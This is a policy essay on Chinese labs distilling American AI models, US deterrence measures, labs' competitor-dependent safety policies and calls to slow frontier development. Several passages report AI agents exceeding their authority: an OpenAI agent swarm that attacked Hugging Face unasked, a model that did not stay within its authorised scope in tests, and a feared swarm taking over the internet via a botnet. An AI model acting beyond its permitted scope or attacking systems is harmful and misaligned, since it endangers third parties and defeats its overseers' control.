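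Later stages of training need far less data, and copied data could matter a great deal there. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek described training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times the number of examples DeepSeek used, although nobody outside MiniMax knows how many of them were any good.

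That result comes from a small student and a much stronger teacher. A Chinese frontier lab already has a strong model, so it has less to gain from a teacher. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first rated the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had copied its style and gained little in knowledge or problem-solving outside the tasks in their training data. Today's distillers collect reasoning and working code, which probably teach a model more than those answers did.

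The timing of Kimi K3 suggests a similar limit. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, only about a month before K3, so Moonshot could have used its answers to polish a nearly finished model but could hardly have designed and pre-trained K3 around them. Distillation probably saved Chinese labs some months and a good deal of money on particular skills such as coding, but the evidence does not support the agencies' stronger claim that it is the core of the labs' work.

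### Denial and punishment

The American measures fit fairly well into Glenn Snyder's distinction between making an act fail and punishing it, but few of them depend on whether a lab distils American models.

| Measure | Type | Stated reason | Can a Chinese lab avoid it by not distilling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and altered answers | Denial | Distillation | Yes |
| November chip rule | Denial | Access to American computing power | No |
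| Listing of Megaspeed and six others | Mainly denial | Risk of chip diversion | No |
| Sanctions in the Ding case | Punishment | Theft of Google's documents | No |
| Removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Mainly self-protection | Data security | No |
| Threatened sanctions and listings | Punishment | Distillation | Presumably, on terms nobody has published |

Companies are responsible for most of the denial. Anthropic looks for patterns that suggest distillation, checks certain kinds of customer more strictly and shares information with other labs. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. The agencies similarly advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. If a lab collects a million answers and 2% contain planted errors, it must find 20,000 mistakes before it can trust the rest. But an honest customer could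 also receive a worse answer without knowing it. Toner warns that many defences will wrongly flag legitimate use, which matters for companies that make their money by selling access.

To deter copying, punishment has to outweigh the large savings that copying offers. Exame cites a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable, so a 2,000-token answer costs ten cents. At that price, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report would cost $1.6 million, and Alibaba's 151 million would cost about $15 million. Most of Alibaba's requests went to other models, so the real cost may have been much lower. Either sum is trivial compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, so closing accounts does little to discourage a lab that can afford to open more.

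Just Security's article therefore argues that only the government can change the labs' incentives, and proposes raising the pressure in three phases. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The legal standard is fairly low, since officials need only a reasonable belief based on specific facts. The president would then create a new sanctions programme, which could stop American cloud companies from renting the labs computing power and could target individual executives and engineers. If the labs still didn't stop copying American models, the United States would block all dealings with them. At each stage the government would say what the labs had to do to end the pressure, such as making verifiable commitments.

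This plan is much closer to workable compellence than what Washington has done. Bessent's warning covered distillation that is covert, industrial in scale and amounts to theft, but he did not say how many exchanges are too many. It is also unclear whether the warning covers buying Claude transcripts from outside data vendors, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. A lab that wanted to comply would therefore have trouble telling what is allowed.

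It would also gain little by doing so, because the chip rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil. Suppose a lab values distillation at 10 and its overseas chips at 40. If a threat to take the chips away has a 50% chance of being carried out, the lab's expected loss is 20, which should deter it. But if a general rule has already removed 80% of those chips, the rest are worth only 8. The expected loss falls to 4, so the lab distils.

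Chip limits may even make distillation more attractive, because a lab with few chips has more use for ready-made answers from someone else's model. Just Security's article describes distillation as one of the ways Chinese firms have adapted to the controls. Anthropic argues, correctly up to a point, that restricting advanced chips limits distillation as well as ordinary training, because copying on this scale requires them.

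Zhipu's case shows that a punishment loses its force as a deterrent once the government has used it. The US government put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, so it could not threaten to list the company again for distillation. If Anthropic's count is right, Zhipu later generated millions of exchanges with Claude.

### Whether any lab changed its behaviour

A deterred lab stops trying to copy American models even where it could succeed, while a lab that meets better defences keeps trying and either fails or looks for an easier target. Only the American companies have the evidence about attempts needed to tell the two cases apart.

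The accusations in February do not seem to have discouraged anyone. Moonshot and DeepSeek appear in Anthropic's September report with far higher counts than before. But the worst penalties threatened in the February report were closed accounts and bad publicity. Bessent made his threat in July, and Anthropic's totals for individual labs cover the months up to July, so they cannot show whether the threat had any effect.

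One lab, Zhipu, did change course. Infobae reports that it first tried to copy the cyber capabilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but gave up when the defences proved too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. This is a success for denial, because Zhipu had to use a weaker teacher model, but it was still distilling Anthropic's models.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November in The Business Times, said that Zhipu had delayed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

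If the report is accurate, Zhipu lost the capacity to develop models as fast as it wanted, and Moonshot may lose it too. Neither company is reported to have decided to stop distilling. The delay also suggests that Zhipu had been relying on distillation, which supports the accusation against it. These conclusions are uncertain because the sources were anonymous, large training runs are often late for ordinary reasons, and a company may prefer to blame American restrictions for its own engineering problems. Moonshot's longer interval was also only a forecast.

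The report also suggests that private defences can do a good deal. In July Semafor's technology editor had argued that a country can't stop software at its border and should harden its defences instead. The evidence so far supports him, at least on whether defences can slow the labs down.

Beijing could change how Chinese labs behave. When Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their users' questions to Claude, they allegedly sent an American company material from the Chinese police and a probable member of the armed forces. The Chinese government has good reason to forbid that, whatever it thinks about American intellectual property. A ban on forwarding users' questions would not end distillation, because labs can write their own questions, but it would remove one source.

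### What the measures cost

Beijing has shown that it will retaliate for measures against its technology companies. In June 2026 it imposed sanctions on ten American military-related companies after Washington barred some leading Chinese technology firms from defence contracts, according to Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. sanctions on tech giants* (2026). It has fewer ways to retaliate against the labs that complained about distillation, because they do little business in China. Restrictions on critical minerals are the more serious danger, according to Just Security's article, because the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Such restrictions would hurt American manufacturers in retaliation for measures that protect American AI companies.

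A week after the sanctions in the Ding case, China's commerce ministry published draft rules on Chinese trade secrets. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the ministry could bar foreign companies from trading with or investing in China if it found that they had stolen Chinese secrets and endangered national interests. It could lift the penalties if a company stopped or paid compensation. The draft gives offenders a clearer way to escape penalties than the United States has given labs that distil American models.

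The prospect of retaliation may also help explain why Washington had not listed Moonshot four months after threatening to. Trump and Xi met twice that autumn, and a listing could have spoiled either meeting. If so, China was more effective at deterring the United States than the United States was at deterring Chinese labs. Other factors may have contributed, such as the difficulty of using secret intelligence in a public case, and nobody outside the administration knows which mattered most. Whatever the reason, each month without a listing makes the threat less believable.

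Denying Chinese labs American chips and the answers of American models also pushes them to manage without American help. Three days before the Reuters report, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Outsiders would need to test that claim, but a lab that loses access to both has good reason to work on efficiency. American defences may therefore slow Chinese labs now but leave them less vulnerable to pressure later.

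Chinese labs are harder to punish when their models are open. An Entity List designation restricts what a company can buy, so it would not stop Americans from downloading the weights of Kimi or DeepSeek models. Full blocking sanctions would go further and could lead cloud companies to drop the models, which many businesses have chosen because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The order against DeepSeek already requires civilian agencies to avoid third-party services built on its models, even if an American company runs them.

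Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons, which is a safety reason for caution about them. But once a lab has published a model's weights, punishing the lab does not remove the copies. Better defences can at most limit what the next model learns from Claude or GPT.

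## How labs reason about foreign and domestic rivals

Executives at frontier labs must regularly decide whether a model is safe enough to release, knowing that their competitors face the same decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety rules that take competitors into account. The rules are voluntary and each company can change its own, but they show in advance how a rival's conduct might change a lab's behaviour.

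### Competitor clauses

Until February 2026, Anthropic's main rule was that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. As an exception, it could lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this rule with promises that themselves depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) defines roughly as models that could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

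| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To be at least as safe as they are, and to delay until it is |
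| A competitor is close and cannot make that argument | No promise to delay |

Anthropic doesn't list the last case, which is the one the other two leave out and the one most like a race. Since April the policy has also included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this is a statement of intent and doesn't bind the company.

Anthropic's reason for changing its rules is that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. Anthropic writes that if a careful lab stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second reason. The old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could oblige the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause.

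The new promises may soon matter. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That sounds very close to the policy's threshold. But since July Anthropic has counted only an actual doubling of the overall pace, so the threshold would not be crossed if AI's help only offset a slowdown from other causes.

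Under a shorter clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its trigger is easy to check because a release is public, whereas Anthropic has to forecast what its competitors will soon develop. The clause may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

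A clause that lets a lab relax its safeguards when a rival is careless makes more sense for some dangers than for others. Suppose a careless rival's model gives terrorists a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second careless model adds little, because they already have the first. But if the danger is that a lab loses control of its own system, each careless project adds a separate 5% risk, so two create a risk of almost 10%. A rival's carelessness is therefore a fairly good reason to relax safeguards against misuse, but a poor reason to relax control over one's own models.

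Neither company's clause distinguishes foreign competitors from American ones, but their rules on customers do. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China or other unsupported countries. It said that Chinese law could force such customers to share data with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to build competing products. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

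### Amodei's case for slowing down and staying ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argues that the industry has to slow down for two reasons (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer, because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

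He proposes that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did. Labs in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. They would need government help because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies do not accelerate while American ones hold back.

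Concern about China also limits how far Amodei would go. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he warns that China taking the lead "would pose grave danger" to America and everyone else. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would preserve the American lead by restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, guarding models against theft and acting against unauthorised distillation.

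### Whether the two aims fit together

On the available figures, American labs could give safety researchers the 12 or more extra months Amodei wants and still stay ahead of China only if China slowed down too. A seven-month lead allows seven months of delay. If American labs worked at half speed while Chinese labs kept their old pace, the lead would be gone after 14 months, and safety researchers would have gained seven. At 80% speed the lead would last 35 months, but the gain would still be seven months.

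Slowing American labs might, however, slow Chinese ones. *America First*, a self-described speculative essay, argues that coordination among American labs would probably also hold back open models elsewhere. Suppose Chinese labs slow by a share d of any American slowdown because they have less to copy. The time gained is then 7/(1 − d) months. Gaining a year would require d to be about 42%, and gaining two years would require about 71%. Nobody has measured d. It is probably above zero, given how much Chinese labs seem to have used Claude's answers, but 71% would be surprising.

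*America First* also notes that labs could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work much. That would protect the lead but do little about Amodei's main fear, because AI speeds up AI research inside the lab, before any release.

Tighter chip controls could make up the difference, and by late November they were reportedly delaying Zhipu. But the controls also make the last part of Amodei's plan harder. China's foreign ministry had already dismissed the American calls for slower development as fearmongering. To Beijing, the offer means that both countries slow down and the United States stays ahead. China might still accept if it feared losing control of AI more than coming second, but Amodei would have to offer more than safety to make acceptance likely.

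Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American advantage could lead China to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. He cites a similar warning that FP Analytics published in March 2025. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic instead hopes for a "commanding lead" that would avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. Both could be right, because a long lead lets the leader take more care but also gives the follower more reason to act early.

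Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself in the essay by fearing that AI will escape human control but treating the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he discusses China. This is not quite fair, since Amodei writes that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and could dominate democracies militarily if they kept it. But Bauschard is right to ask why anyone should assume that the United States would keep control of such systems.

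In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. This is a good question because such a pause would remove the objection about authoritarian states such as China and leave the other two. If Amodei would still refuse, his position does not depend on China. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would learn that it could not build AI safely.

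### How other labs and their staff replied

According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But a few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

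"Pacing the Frontier" is also the title of an open letter by AI company employees, to which Amodei's first essay links. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes a post about the position of many such employees by Joe Benton, who had just left a safety team at Anthropic. They feel that their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". They think that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Anthropic also uses the point about less conscientious people to justify its competitor clause, but Benton treats it as part of a trap.

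### What "China will win" can mean

A company that warns of a Chinese victory in AI may be worried about national security. The same speech can also help it seek protection from Chinese competitors, lighter regulation or government contracts.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies have used the warning about falling behind China since 2017, when China released its national AI plan. The article is based largely on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the US behind Chinese competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in an essay against AI safety rules.

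Military suppliers used the warning to ask for larger budgets. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir, whose chief executive has warned that either America or its adversaries will "own AI", won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War". Six weeks later he and his co-authors published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a bid for AI dominance.

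Investors can profit too. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the free world's survival depended on building far more computing and power capacity. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer puts the fund's size at over $1.5 billion.

This is good evidence that the people who tell the race story often gain from it, but much weaker evidence that they don't believe it, and no evidence that it is false. The story also came from government, since in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was asking technology firms to help the military keep up with China. Transformer has an interest too, and discloses that its main funder also supported some of the think tanks that shaped President Biden's chip controls and has close links with Anthropic.

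Chhabra (2025), who handled national security policy at Anthropic, put the companies' case to the Senate. He said that American leadership in intelligence, science and military power may depend on leading in frontier AI, and that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and chips and lagged meaningfully only in chips. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 show that a Chinese model can already carry out a simulated network attack, though much less reliably than the best American models. A lasting Chinese lead in that skill would endanger American networks, even if it fell far short of giving China military domination.

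The policies a company supports give some clue to its motives. Anthropic supports chip controls, which cost Nvidia sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so either security or commercial motives could explain its support. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* sets aside the commercial threat from DeepSeek and defends the controls on security grounds alone. He could be sincere about this and his company could still benefit. Anthropic's refusal of Chinese-owned customers is better evidence of a security motive because it cost the company money. So is its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, because a company interested mainly in contracts would have accepted them. Citing China only to oppose regulation is weaker evidence, since the company gives nothing up by doing so.

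### Did anyone speed up when a competitor stopped?

An American lab's closest competitor is usually another American lab, because the best Chinese models are months behind. Amodei's example of healthy competition is also domestic. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

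Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 tested how competitors respond when a lab stops work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted its vice-president of research, Amelia Glaese, as saying the work would wait "as long as it takes" to meet stricter requirements. In the autumn OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public.

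No lab is publicly known to have accelerated because another had paused. The visible replies favoured restraint. Altman matched Amodei's promise within a day, and within a few hours of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. But labs don't publish their training schedules, and a competitor gains on a paused lab by carrying on as before. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its pause weakened its competitive position, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards.

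Chinese labs did not visibly speed up either, though their shortage of chips may explain that. The clearest acceleration in 2026 followed an American advance, when Beijing pressed its companies to match Mythos. So far, rivals' new models have prompted more acceleration than their pauses have, but one year of short pauses is too little evidence to show that a long one would be safe.

Competition seems to affect how long a lab will wait on its own before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Amodei recommends that all labs wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days and says it may lengthen the wait. The shorter period roughly reflects how long the company thinks it can wait if its rivals don't, although it may also want to test the idea first. Investors weren't obviously alarmed. Anthropic's shares, listed that month, were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the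 announcement.

### How Chinese labs describe the race

In public, Chinese developers mostly talk about catching up with particular companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese publication Waves in July 2024 that his goal was AGI and that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. He also said that keeping a model closed gives its developer only a temporary advantage.

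At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. He said American labs could devote huge amounts of computing to research, while his own team used most of its computing to serve customers. Tang Jie of Zhipu said at the same conference that the gap might be widening. Both executives had reason to sound modest, since a confident forecast could invite tighter controls, but the American lead in chips supports their assessment.

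Some Chinese engineers also object to American labs' language about China. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and attributed about 40% of his decision to the company's hostile statements about China. He is one person, but labs compete for a small number of specialists, many of them Chinese, so such statements can drive away people a lab needs.

Some Chinese researchers share the safety worries. Chen Deli of DeepSeek said at a state-organised conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. This doesn't prove that Chinese labs would slow down if American labs did, and their government could overrule them either way.

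### What labs and states can each do alone

A lab can act within hours and without anyone's permission. It can hold back a model, close a suspicious account, hire a rival's engineers or publish a safety method that a competitor in Beijing may adopt the next day. A government would need a law or a treaty for most of these, and usually cannot see inside a lab well enough to know which step is needed. Labs can also give outside evaluators access, but Mowshowitz reports that evaluators have received less than the full employee-like access the labs promised, because the labs want to protect their intellectual property.

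A lab can't lawfully agree with its competitors to slow down without government permission, and it can't make them report their progress truthfully. OpenAI wants to base common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between labs, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. A government could require every domestic lab to run the same test in front of inspectors. It could also impose limits on a company whose chief executive thinks a slowdown is unnecessary. But the American government has little authority over foreign developers. It can deny chips to Moonshot and Zhipu, but only the Chinese government can order them to slow down.
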